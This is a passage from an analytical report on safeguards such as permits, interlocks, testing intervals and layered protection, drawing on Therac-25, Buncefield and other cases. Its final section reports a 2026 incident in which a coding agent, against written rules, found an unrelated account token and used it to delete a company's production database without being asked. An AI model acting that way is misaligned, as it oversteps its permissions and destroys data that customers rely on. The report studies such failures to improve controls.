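Insurers' engineers found many of the same weaknesses at larger and more hazardous sites. Barrett and Scott (2012), in *Permits Around the World*, reviewed permit systems at around 90 oil, gas and petrochemical sites. Some sites did not require hand-back signatures, and at others staff often ignored the requirement. In some areas, electrical breakers with a tag but no lock were not unusual. Rules requiring padlocks on isolation valves were much less common than rules for locking electrical equipment, though the best systems did require valve padlocks.

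Some sites still filed permits for finished and suspended jobs together, so staff could overlook incomplete work. One company was proud of how many audits it had done but seemed unconcerned that a high proportion of the permits were defective. At some sites, every permit listed "work safely" as its only precaution.

In one case from these surveys, a maintenance crew handed back a pump with the drain valve open and the hose they had used to empty it still attached. The site inspection missed both. When operators refilled the pump, hydrocarbons escaped near a work team. The liquid leaked out as soon as it entered the casing, so an interlock would have had to hold the inlet valve shut to prevent the leak. A drain valve interlock like the one described earlier might have prevented the pump from starting, but it would not have stopped this leak.

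Barrett and Scott concluded that, nearly 25 years after Piper Alpha, companies had still not universally applied several of its lessons. Their evidence is broad but thin, since they worked mainly from procedures and could rarely visit more than one or two jobs at each site. They give no percentages for missed hand-backs or missing locks. Together with the British surveys, their evidence suggests that Piper Alpha's permit system was fairly ordinary, although the amount of gas connected to the platform was unusual.

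### What accident records leave out

In *Contribution of Permit to Work to Process Safety Accident*, Yan, Siong and colleagues (2017) tried to measure how much permits contribute to serious accidents. They searched more than 1,000 reports from 1990 to 2015 and kept about 600 that concerned process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. The reports came from American, European, Japanese and German databases and from one petrochemical plant in Malaysia. They sorted the causes into 14 categories, including training, operating procedures and permits. Because one accident could have several causes, the 600 or so accidents produced 1,690 attributions, of which 118 (7%) were to permits.

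That 7% is the permits' share of all causes. If each of the 118 attributions belongs to a different accident, permits contributed to 118 of about 600 accidents, or nearly 20%. The two percentages differ because the average accident had 2.8 causes. If the investigators had found two more causes for every accident, none of them related to permits, the total would rise to about 2,890 attributions and the permits' share would fall to 4%, but permits would have contributed to the same accidents.

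The similarity between these figures and HSE's from 1987 (7% against 6%, and about 20% in both) is probably a coincidence. HSE's 20% is a share of maintenance accidents in one country, while the 20% from Yan and colleagues is a share of process accidents of every kind in several countries. Yan and colleagues also state that the contribution of permits has not declined in two decades, but they publish no yearly figures to support this.

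Hot work, such as welding, accounted for 32 of the 118 permit cases, and opening pipes or vessels accounted for 20. These numbers cannot show which kind of permit is least reliable, because nobody knows how many of each kind the plants issued. Hot work may come first only because plants do a lot of it.

Every figure drawn from accident records has the same gap, because the records don't count the permits that worked. Riley and Weyman found that most of the companies they studied issued fewer than four permits a day. A hundred plants that each issued three a day for 250 working days would issue 75,000 a year. If they had one permit-related accident a year among them, the failure rate would be one in 75,000. That rate wouldn't show how much protection permits add, because most of the jobs would probably have ended safely without one. To measure that protection, researchers would have to compare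 similar jobs done with and without permits, and no responsible employer would open a pipe of flammable liquid without a permit for an experiment.

Surveys of ordinary plants can also help investigators judge whether a fault found after an accident contributed to it. If two-thirds of plants fail to identify hazards adequately, investigators should expect to find that fault after roughly two-thirds of accidents, even if it caused none of them. A common fault is a convincing cause when it is more frequent at plants that had accidents, or when investigators can trace the steps from the fault to the harm. Cullen's inquiry traced those steps by working out what the night shift knew and how condensate could have reached the flange.

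### Testing the hierarchy of controls

If NIOSH's ranking is right, engineered controls should prevent more injuries than rules and training do. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviews research published up to July 2015. The team screened about 43,000 references and kept 100 studies, which tested 120 interventions in total.

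Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, which used chance to decide which workplaces or groups received the intervention. Another 30 were controlled before-and-after studies, which compared changes in groups that did and did not receive the intervention but did not assign them at random. The remaining 54 tracked injuries or behaviour over time, often in a single group. Of all the studies, 17 concerned engineered controls.

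The table gives some of the results that Dyreborg and colleagues collected. Most are odds ratios. An odds ratio divides the odds of injury with the intervention by the odds without it, so 1 means no difference and 0.5 means the odds are halved. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval, which shows roughly how large or small the effect could be, given the data. If the interval includes 1, the intervention may have had no effect.

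| Intervention | Design | Odds ratio for injury |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-cutting machines in place of some chainsaw work | Controlled before-and-after | 0.27 (0.14–0.52) |
| Redesigned production line at a paper mill | Controlled before-and-after | 0.44 (0.26–0.74) |
| Safer knives for opening boxes | Controlled before-and-after | 0.51 (0.19–1.37) |
| Needles with a safety device | Randomised trial | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
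| Teaching and education, three studies pooled | Controlled before-and-after | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
| State safety programme for loggers, mainly training and site visits | Measurements over time | 1.00 (0.44–2.27) |

Dyreborg and colleagues concluded that engineered controls were more effective than other approaches, especially when they worked without anyone deciding to use them. Trying to change individuals' attitudes or behaviour mostly had little or no effect. The two logging studies are useful to compare because both come from West Virginia. Injuries fell sharply at companies that started using the machines, while the safety programme made no detectable difference.

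#### How strong the evidence is

The controlled before-and-after studies gave a pooled odds ratio of 0.28 (0.10–0.75) for effects within a year, which would mean that engineered controls cut the odds of injury by almost three-quarters. That average rests on only two studies. One is the study of box knives in the table. The other tested safer containers for used needles, and the pooled figure uses its odds ratio for injuries from the containers themselves, which was 0.18. The containers evidently worked, but most injuries from sharp instruments came from other sources, so the odds ratio for all such injuries was only 0.85.

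Only one randomised trial, which tested safety needles, measured injuries. It found a 28% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a large reduction to a large increase. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial neither confirms nor contradicts the pooled result.

The claim about "decision-to-use" also has mixed support. Dyreborg and colleagues separated passive controls, which work automatically, from active ones, which somebody has to operate. In the studies with a comparison group, passive controls had an odds ratio of 0.31. But in the studies that followed injuries over time, the figures were nearly the same, at 0.58 for passive controls and 0.55 for active ones. The interval for active controls was wider and just included 1.

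Individual cases support the claim better. In two studies, hospitals introduced safer needle devices, trained their staff and then removed the old devices. Needle injuries fell by 80% in one and 51% in the other. A Texas hospital introduced safer syringes but left the old ones available, and injuries fell by only 22%. In another study, few staff adopted equipment for lifting patients, and it had little effect. Other differences between the hospitals could have contributed, but the availability of the old devices is a plausible explanation for the smaller fall in Texas, since a safer needle cannot protect a nurse who uses an old one.

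The review's categories also differ from NIOSH's. Dyreborg and colleagues counted a second pair of surgical gloves and a new protective uniform for firefighters as engineered controls, but NIOSH would normally class both as personal protective equipment, the lowest level of its hierarchy. Both did well, so part of the apparent success of engineered controls comes from protective equipment.

Another result in the review suggests that strict enforcement can make a low-ranking control work. A metalworking site in Norway made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million hours worked, a 93% drop, and the improvement was still there ten years later. The study had no comparison group, but such a sudden and lasting change is hard to attribute to chance. The improvement depended on an employer willing to keep checking and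 to dismiss people.

#### A law that requires locks

One study in the review compared deaths in American manufacturing before and after OSHA's lockout/tagout standard took effect. It found no reduction after adjusting for other trends (odds ratio 1.05, 0.87–1.27). The researchers suggested that many employers were not complying. Once a padlock is on the switch, it works regardless of what people do, but someone has to put it there for every job, and a law requiring that is a procedural control.

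American legislation on needle injuries, which required employers to provide safer devices, had a clearer effect, with an odds ratio of 0.68 (0.66–0.70). Once a hospital has bought the new needles and removed the old ones, nurses no longer have to remember the law each time they give an injection. The two laws also dealt with very different hazards, and a reduction in deaths is harder to detect because deaths are much rarer than needle injuries.

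#### Who gets an engineered control

In most of these studies, companies or hospitals chose whether to install the control, so it is hard to tell how much the control itself changed. A company that buys expensive new machinery may also have better managers or newer buildings. Companies also tend to act after a bad year. Accident numbers vary by chance, so a better year is likely to follow an unusually bad one whatever the company does (regression to the mean). Before the paper mill redesigned its production line, accidents there were about six times as frequent as in the comparison department, so some of the later improvement might have happened without the redesign.

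Dyreborg and colleagues rated the evidence for 42% of the 120 interventions as low quality. They could not test for publication bias, which occurs when journals print successful results more often than failures. Most of the studies measured common injuries such as needle pricks and strained backs. Only four dealt specifically with deaths, and none took place offshore. Controls that prevent frequent minor injuries may differ greatly from a control that has to work once in 30 years.

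The largest gap in the evidence on permits is that no study in the review tested a permit system against an interlock. Only two of the 120 interventions were purely administrative controls, one a crime-prevention scheme for liquor stores and the other a set of hygiene precautions for nurses. Dyreborg and colleagues judged the evidence on such controls insufficient. The studies give good reason to replace a dangerous tool with a safer one and remove the old one. Preferring a locked valve to a permit is a reasonable extension of that finding, but it rests more on cases such as Piper Alpha than on trials.

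### The objection from hospitals

Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, doubt that the hierarchy suits healthcare at all. They studied teams at four British hospitals who had learned to look for hazards before anyone was harmed. Two teams worked on medication safety, one on sepsis and one on blood clots. The teams planned 42 controls in total. Using NIOSH's levels, the researchers classified 35 as administrative, six as engineered and one as a substitution, in which a hospital replaced three kinds of pump for preventing clots with a single standard one.

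The administrative share of 83% is well above the 54% that Ajslev and colleagues counted among Danish building coordinators. This could mean that hospital staff are bad at designing safeguards, or that they have little power to change equipment and buildings. Liberati and colleagues consider a third possibility, that the ranking undervalues the controls that hospitals need.

Their first objection is that each level groups unlike things together. "Training" can mean a lecture or a realistic team simulation, which may not work equally well. In their own study, administrative controls included a trolley stocked with equipment for treating sepsis, a patient survey, and a poster showing the month's best performers. Engineered controls included prescribing software that held back each prescription until a pharmacist had checked it, although this protects patients only if the pharmacist notices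 the error. Two of the researchers classified the controls independently and disagreed on about one in seven.

Their second argument is that a control works if it addresses the cause of the hazard, so training may do more than new equipment when staff don't know a procedure. The third is that the hierarchy ignores how an organisation puts a control into practice, including whether senior managers support it and influential doctors accept it. The Texas syringes illustrate this for an engineered control, which achieved less because the hospital left the alternative in place.

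None of this shows that administrative controls work as well as engineered ones. Liberati and colleagues counted the controls that hospital teams planned and did not measure whether patients became safer. Teams may choose a weak control because it is cheap and within their authority. The review by Dyreborg and colleagues also counts against the objection, because much of its best evidence for engineered controls comes from hospitals.

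The argument about fit is the most persuasive of the three, because an interlock can only block an action that its designer identified in advance. It can keep a pump from starting while a valve is open, but it cannot make a doctor recognise sepsis in a patient with unusual symptoms. The same distinction applies to some tasks for AI agents. An operator who fears that an agent will delete a database can withhold the means to do it. If the operator fears that the agent will overlook a warning in a long log file, there is no single action to block, so the operator has to rely on better instructions, a second check or a person who reads the log.

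## Therac-25 and Buncefield: interlocks removed or out of service

An interlock protects people only while it is in place and working. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine lacked interlocks that an earlier model had. At the Buncefield fuel depot, each tank had a switch to prevent overflow, but the switch on one tank could not operate on the night that tank overflowed.

### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed eleven of the machines. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. They could not get detailed information about how AECL managed its software development, so their account is less certain about why the faults arose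 than about the faults themselves.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam. For electrons, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. X-rays needed a current about 100 times stronger, because the filter that evened out the beam also absorbed much of it. A third turntable position put a mirror in the beam's path so that staff could aim with ordinary light while the beam stayed off. The main danger was that a strong beam would fire with the turntable in the wrong position.

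The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. Its computer was added to a machine that could already work without one. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection, so software did many of the checks. One programmer wrote that software over several years, partly from older routines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

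#### A fault the older machine could tolerate

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then quickly corrected it. Once the operator had entered a mode, the program loaded the matching beam settings and began setting several magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for edits throughout, but a programming error ended the checks early. The program therefore kept the X-ray settings, while a separate routine read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The software apparently did not check that the beam settings matched the turntable position.

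The patient was due to receive 180 rads and got an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. The machine shut off the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The beam also overwhelmed the radiation sensors, so the display showed a dose far too low. The operator pressed a key to continue, and the patient felt a second shock. He died five months later. In April the same editing sequence on the same machine caused a fatal overdose in another patient.

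The Therac-20 had the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiotherapy centre, noticed that its Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week when new students started using it, then ran normally for months. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that some of these corrections triggered the error behind the Texas accidents, but the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

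This comparison is unusually direct because both machines had the error, and it injured people only where the hardware protection was missing. But good interlocks can also hide a fault. On the Therac-20 the error looked like an electrical nuisance, and nobody traced it until after the deaths in Texas. A program's clean record on a protected machine is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe on an unprotected one. Similarly, an AI agent's good behavior inside a sandbox is weak evidence that it will be safe with access to the systems outside it.

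#### A check that the software skipped

The last overdose, at Yakima in Washington state in January 1987, came from an error in a software interlock. While staff prepared a treatment, the program ran one routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. But the counter could only hold values from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

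An operator gave the "set" command on one of those passes, while the turntable was still in the mirror position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. If operators give the command at random moments, about one command in 256 will coincide with a skipped check. Ed Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depended on such precise timing. The machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and hospitals without an accident.

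#### Forty malfunctions a day

Many faults only paused the Therac-25, and the operator could resume by pressing "P", up to five times. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The screen identified some faults only by a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. One operator involved in an overdose testified to becoming insensitive to malfunctions, and had been taught in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

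At Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the display showed that the patient had received no dose, so the operator pressed "P" to continue after each of four pauses. This was standard procedure and had always been harmless. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to remove the option to continue after a dose-rate fault, but AECL only cut the number of retries from five to three.

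Leveson and Turner nevertheless consider the user interface a side issue. Even an operator who studied every message at Hamilton or Tyler would have read that the dose was too low. People cannot catch a machine's error if their only information about it comes from the machine and is wrong.

#### Putting the hardware back

AECL suspected that a turntable switch had caused the Hamilton overdose, but could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switches and told hospitals that the change was an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. When a patient at Yakima developed unexplained burns that December, staff discounted the machine as the cause, partly because of this figure. The Canadian regulator and a consultant for the Hamilton clinic had both recommended a turntable sensor independent of the computer, but AECL did not fit one at the time.

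After the second Texas accident, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open, so that operators could no longer go back and edit a prescription. This physical control blocked the one route to an overdose that AECL then understood, but the fault at Yakima the following January did not involve that key.

In February 1987 the American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine. The final repair plan, in July, combined software corrections with new hardware. A circuit would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whichever error had caused it. A separate sensor would show the turntable's position, and an interlock would keep the beam off if the turntable was in the mirror position. Miller wrote that the FDA could not be certain anyone had found every dangerous software error, but was confident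 that the added protection would prevent catastrophic results.

Hardware alone would not have been enough, because the sensors that gave the false low readings in Texas were also hardware. Leveson and Turner recommend designing dangerous systems so that no single failure can cause an accident, with all the software counted as one component. By that standard, a program that both sets the beam and checks its own settings provides only one layer of protection.

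### The switch at Buncefield

The Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire stored fuel from three pipelines. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing into its Tank 912. According to *Buncefield*, the official account by the Competent Authority (HSE and the Environment Agency), the tank's level gauge stuck at 03:05 the next morning, so the display stopped changing while the tank continued to fill. The gauge's three high-level alarms all relied on the same frozen reading, so none sounded.

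By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and more than 250,000 litres escaped. The vapour exploded shortly after 06:01 and started a fire that lasted five days. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

A separate high-level switch should have sounded an alarm and closed the pipeline valves automatically. When the tank's floating lid rose far enough, it would lift a weight, which would move a magnet and trigger the shutdown. Technicians could test the switch by raising a lever, which moved the magnet in the same way. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, also sold the design for detecting low fuel levels, where technicians tested it by lowering the lever. On a high-level switch like the one at Tank 912, lowering the lever disabled the protection.

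#### What the padlock was for

TAV intended a padlock to hold the lever horizontal in normal use. TAV did not make clear to Motherwell Control Systems, the installer, that the switch might not work without one. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. After periodic tests they left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

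Without the padlock, an automatic shutdown could happen only if the last person to test the switch had left the lever level and it had stayed there. Even with a padlock, the technician would have had to refit it after every test. The design was also not fail-safe in this respect, because a lowered lever neither stopped the filling nor warned the control room. TAV later added a pin that prevents the lever from dropping below level. Unlike the padlock, the pin stays in place during a test, so nobody has to remember to put it back.

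This kind of dependence is easy to miss in a list of safeguards. An auditor could have correctly recorded that Tank 912 had an independent automatic shutdown and that technicians tested it. The auditor would have found the weakness only by asking what state the switch was in after the test.

#### Running without protection

The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times Motherwell attended, but nobody established the cause. Staff did not use the defect log consistently, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. One supervisor worried that the gauge was unreliable and asked for a second independent switch.

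Some supervisors also believed that a red emergency stop button on the tank display would close the valves, but nobody had ever built that function into the system.

By early April 2004, people at the depot knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank until Motherwell fitted the new switch on 1 July. Another busy petrol tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months. As with Piper Alpha's fire pumps, production continued while an automatic protection was unavailable. A further interlock could have blocked new deliveries to any tank whose switch was out of service, although it would have needed a way to detect that.

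The Competent Authority traces these problems to poor management, including heavy workloads and weak oversight of contractors. HSE's *Buncefield response* records convictions against five companies and almost £10 million in fines and costs. The convicted companies included TAV and Motherwell as well as those that ran the depot.

### Safeguards that people defeat on purpose

Nobody at Buncefield seems to have meant to disable the switch, but safety specialists say that people often disable safeguards on factory machines deliberately. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a survey by Germany's statutory accident insurers of 839 people, mostly safety professionals. On average, they estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in the companies they knew, with 17.2% defeated only for certain tasks and 10% permanently. Permanent defeat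 is especially dangerous because other people may use the machine without knowing that its protection is gone.

Respondents most often linked the practice to troubleshooting (63%), setting up (52%) and repair (51%). These jobs often require someone to watch the machine move or make precise adjustments. If the machine has no safe mode for that, a closed guard stops the worker from doing the job. Movable guards, such as interlocked doors, were the most affected, and 45% of respondents said people defeated them frequently or permanently. Only 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which hinder work less.

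Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*, examined 202 cases and found that some machines had operating modes nobody could use without defeating a safeguard. People also defeated safeguards to work faster, and often suffered no bad consequences. Operators rated the danger much lower than inspectors did. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* likewise names shortcomings in a machine's safety design as the most common reason for defeating safeguards. More training might correct operators' underestimate of the danger, but it would not let a fitter see inside a closed machine.

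Managers often know when safeguards have been defeated. In the later survey, 51% of respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines at companies where managers tolerated this and 22.9% at companies where managers did not. The corresponding accident figures were 36.8% and 17.9%, apparently the shares of respondents who knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard. Tolerance may well cause accidents, but the gap could overstate the effect because managers can also learn of a defeated safeguard through an accident.

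All these percentages are estimates, because nobody inspected a random sample of machines. DGUV recruited people through trade fairs, seminars and social media, which probably attracted those already interested in the problem. The figures are still high enough that an operator should not assume an interlock is active just because the machine came with one. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the same survey, gives an estimate of about 10,000 resulting injuries a year.

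It is hard to tell whether defeating protective devices has become less common. In the 2006 study, specialists estimated that 37% of protective devices in metalworking were defeated at least some of the time. The newer average is lower, at 27.2%, but it covers many industries. For wood and metal companies alone, the new estimate was 39.6% of machines. Even so, most respondents believed that the practice had declined over the previous decade.

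### How testing affects reliability

A protection's average probability of failure on demand is the average chance that it has already failed when it is needed. If hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year and the protection is tested every T years, this probability is about λT/2, as with the stuck valve described earlier. At a time t after a successful test, the chance that the protection has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when λt is small. This chance rises steadily from zero to about λT just before the next test, so its average is about half of that.

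With λ = 0.02, or one failure every 50 years on average, yearly tests give 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, and tests every five years give 0.02 × 5 / 2 = 0.05. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* explains that this number is also the average fraction of time that the protection is unavailable, which is about four days a year with yearly tests and 18 with five-yearly tests. If a tank would otherwise overflow once every ten years, it would overflow once every 1,000 years with yearly tests and once every 200 years with five-yearly tests.

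HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts the formula to protections that face a demand no more than once a year. The formula also assumes that the test finds every dangerous fault. HSE's example is a valve with a total failure rate of 0.016 per year. With a full test every four years, the average probability that the valve fails when needed is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which can find only some of the faults, reduces this to 0.015. Running the partial test every hour would reduce it no further than 0.014, because only the full test, every four years, can find the other faults.

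Buncefield's problem was worse, because the test could leave the switch disabled. Lundteigen (2007) treats failures that functional tests cannot reveal as a separate contribution to the probability of failure, and notes that they are often systematic. Suppose a technician leaves the lever down after one test in 20, and it stays down until the next test. With λ = 0.02 and yearly tests, the average probability of failure is about 0.06 instead of 0.01. Monthly tests would almost eliminate the contribution from ordinary faults, but the total would still be about 0.05. The next test would not reveal the mistake, because raising the lever would trigger the alarm as expected.

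### When two layers multiply

A second layer of protection reduces risk less when the same cause can disable both layers. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails *when the first has already failed*. Suppose each layer fails one time in 20. If the failures are independent, both layers fail one time in 400 (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). But if whatever disables the first layer has a 50% chance of also disabling the second, both fail one time in 40 (0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025).

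Testing both layers on the same day makes their failures slightly dependent even when the faults are unrelated, because both layers are most likely to be in a failed state just before the next test. For two identical layers, Lundteigen and Rausand give the average probability that both are failed as (λT)²/3, a third higher than the product of the two layers' averages. To account for shared causes, they also assume that a fraction β of failures disables both layers at once. The table uses their formulas with λ = 0.02.

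| Probability of failure on demand | Tested yearly | Tested every five years |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Two layers, multiplying the averages | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| Two layers with independent faults, tested together | 0.00013 | 0.0033 |
| Two layers, tested together, 10% of failures shared | 0.0011 | 0.0077 |

With yearly tests, multiplying the layers' failure probabilities would give a hundredfold improvement over one layer if their failures were independent. If one failure in ten is shared, the improvement is about ninefold. Making each layer more reliable would not raise it above tenfold unless the fraction of shared failures also fell.

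AECL may have made this mistake on a larger scale. Leveson and Turner suggest that it arrived at its claim of a 100,000-fold improvement by combining the small probabilities that the switch and the other interlocks would fail. Such a calculation leaves out software errors, which could defeat several checks at once.

Although the gauge and the switch on Tank 912 used different sensors, Motherwell maintained the gauge and had installed the switch, and the same managers failed to follow up problems with either. According to the Competent Authority, the failings of each device also made the depot rely more on the other. Multiplying their individual failure rates would therefore have given a misleading estimate of the chance that both would fail. The same would be true of a person and a classifier reviewing the same AI agent if both tend to miss the same dangerous actions.

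## PocketOS, 2026: an instruction not to delete and a credential that allowed it

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depended on. Written rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions, but it found a credential that allowed deletion.

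The agent was a coding tool made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Another company, Railway, hosted the database. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, gave the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the sequence of events but conflict over the credential and the backups. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but printed none from either, so the details about Cursor's tool come from Crane.

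### The deletion and the recovery

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. Although no one had asked it to delete anything, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database. It looked for a token that would let it send commands to Railway and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent a single request with the token and the volume's identifier, and Railway deleted the volume at once. Crane says this took nine seconds.

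The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too. Crane restored the service from a three-month-old copy, which lacked every reservation and new customer since. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

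Crane had been waiting roughly 30 hours when he wrote his post, and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. News reports often present this wait as the length of the outage. According to Leib, Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, while Tom's Hardware (2026) dates the announcement to Monday, 27 April, a difference that may only reflect a time zone. PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for about two days, although it was running on the old copy for part of that time.

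Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. So most of the delay came before the technical work began, even though Crane had posted to Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all its data back.

### What the token allowed

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions and that nobody could restrict one by operation, environment or resource. This is partly wrong, because Railway's *Public API* lists an account token, which gives access to everything the user owns; a workspace token; and a project token, which gives access to only one environment in one project. Abdelwahab says Crane's token was an account token, the broadest kind, but concedes that Railway's token page did not make the right choice obvious.

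But Crane was right about operations, since all three types limit where a token works but not what it can do there. On Railway's forum, mariocodesforfun asked for a read-only token, and another user wanted one for work with AI agents. PocketOS presumably needed its token for the domains of its live service. The narrowest token that could do that job would have been a project token for the production environment, but using it might not have saved the database, because it could probably have deleted the production volume too.

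The disagreement over backups is similar. Crane complained that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself. Railway had warned in its documentation before the incident that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". A customer worried about accidentally erasing the production volume while clearing test data had also asked about this weakness on the company's forum (tlonny, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*). Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. Neither he nor Cooper specifies which copy the team restored. In either case, there was a copy that the token could not delete, but PocketOS did not know it could count on one.

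### The safeguards in place

PocketOS had several safeguards, or believed it had. The table puts the five questions from the start of the report to each of them.

| Safeguard | Works if the agent ignores its rules? | Can the agent alter or bypass it? | Who can make an exception? | Did it cover this deletion? | How was it tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules from Cursor and PocketOS | No | Yes, by not following them | The user, and in practice the agent | On paper | No test reported |
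| Separation of staging from production | Not against an account token | Yes, with that token | Anyone holding the token | No | No test reported |
| Token intended only for domains | No | Yes, by using it for something else | Anyone holding the token | No | Crane did not know its powers |
| Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions | Yes | Yes, by calling the API directly | Railway | No, only deletions from the dashboard | In everyday use on the dashboard |
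| Backups tied to the volume | Yes, if the data is damaged but the volume survives | Yes, by deleting the volume | Anyone able to delete the volume | No | No practice restore reported |
| Copies that Railway kept out of the token's reach | Yes | Apparently not | Railway | Yes, for recovery | By this recovery, if not before |

The written rules were procedural controls, and at least one was narrower than the news coverage implied. The agent later quoted an instruction never to run destructive *git* commands unless the user asked. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not strictly cover a hosting company's database. PocketOS's own rules were broader. According to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, for which Crane shared his screen with an interviewer, they directly prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. A sensible engineer would have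 applied either rule to the volume, but neither rule could block the request.

PocketOS assumed that staging and production were separate. They had different names and purposes, but an account token worked in both. Buncefield's supervisors made a comparable mistake in thinking that the red button would close the valves. The token's restriction to domains was even weaker, because it existed only in Crane's intention when he created it.

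Railway's 48-hour delay was an engineered control, but it covered only volumes deleted from the dashboard. Users had two days to undo those deletions, whereas a deletion through the API was immediate and final. The delay applied only to the way its designers expected people to work, as did the interlock at Formosa Plastics, which held shut a valve that an air hose could still force open.

Cursor also advertised guardrails that could stop commands that would destroy a production environment, and a planning mode that limited agents to reading until someone approved the plan. Crane treats the deletion as a failure of these features, but he does not say whether either was switched on, so we cannot conclude that the agent got past them. According to Crane, Cooper's first reaction was that the deletion should have been impossible because "we have evals for this", meaning automated tests of an agent's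 behavior. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, but they would not have caught another company's agent calling the API with a token it had found.

### Preventing the deletion and limiting the loss

A token that could only edit domains would have prevented the deletion by itself. Even if the agent had ignored every rule, mistaken production for staging and sent the same request, Railway would have refused it. Railway did not offer such a token, but Crane could have achieved the same protection by keeping the existing token where the agent could not read it.

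Giving the agent a staging-only token would not have been enough while the more powerful token remained in the file. The agent already had a credential for its task, and it searched for another when that one failed.

Crane's first demand afterwards was for a confirmation step that no agent could complete, such as a text message to the owner, because having to type "DELETE" would slow down a person but not an agent. This would combine two kinds of control. Railway's software would hold the request whatever the agent did, and the outcome would then depend on whether the recipient read the message properly. People who answer many approval prompts may stop reading them properly.

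The 48-hour delay would have limited the loss if it had applied to the API. The database would still have disappeared from the live service on Friday afternoon, but Crane noticed within minutes and could have undone the deletion. A daily backup held by another company would have helped less, because PocketOS could have lost up to a day of bookings and needed time to restore the rest. Both measures still work when a deletion has an unforeseen cause, but a restricted token may not.

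Railway has since extended the delay to deletions through the API, as a staff member confirmed in a forum thread (sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*). Abdelwahab writes that the same thing "can't happen moving forward", which is true of the particular request the agent made. But a user can also wipe a volume, which erases its contents without deleting it. In May 2026, staff told a customer who had accidentally replaced a production volume that the 48 hours applied if the customer had deleted the old volume but not if they had wiped it (muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*). In a guide from August 2026, Railway still warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and recommended exporting the data separately. In its authentication guide from the same month, Railway advised customers to choose the narrowest token, but listed the same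 three types.

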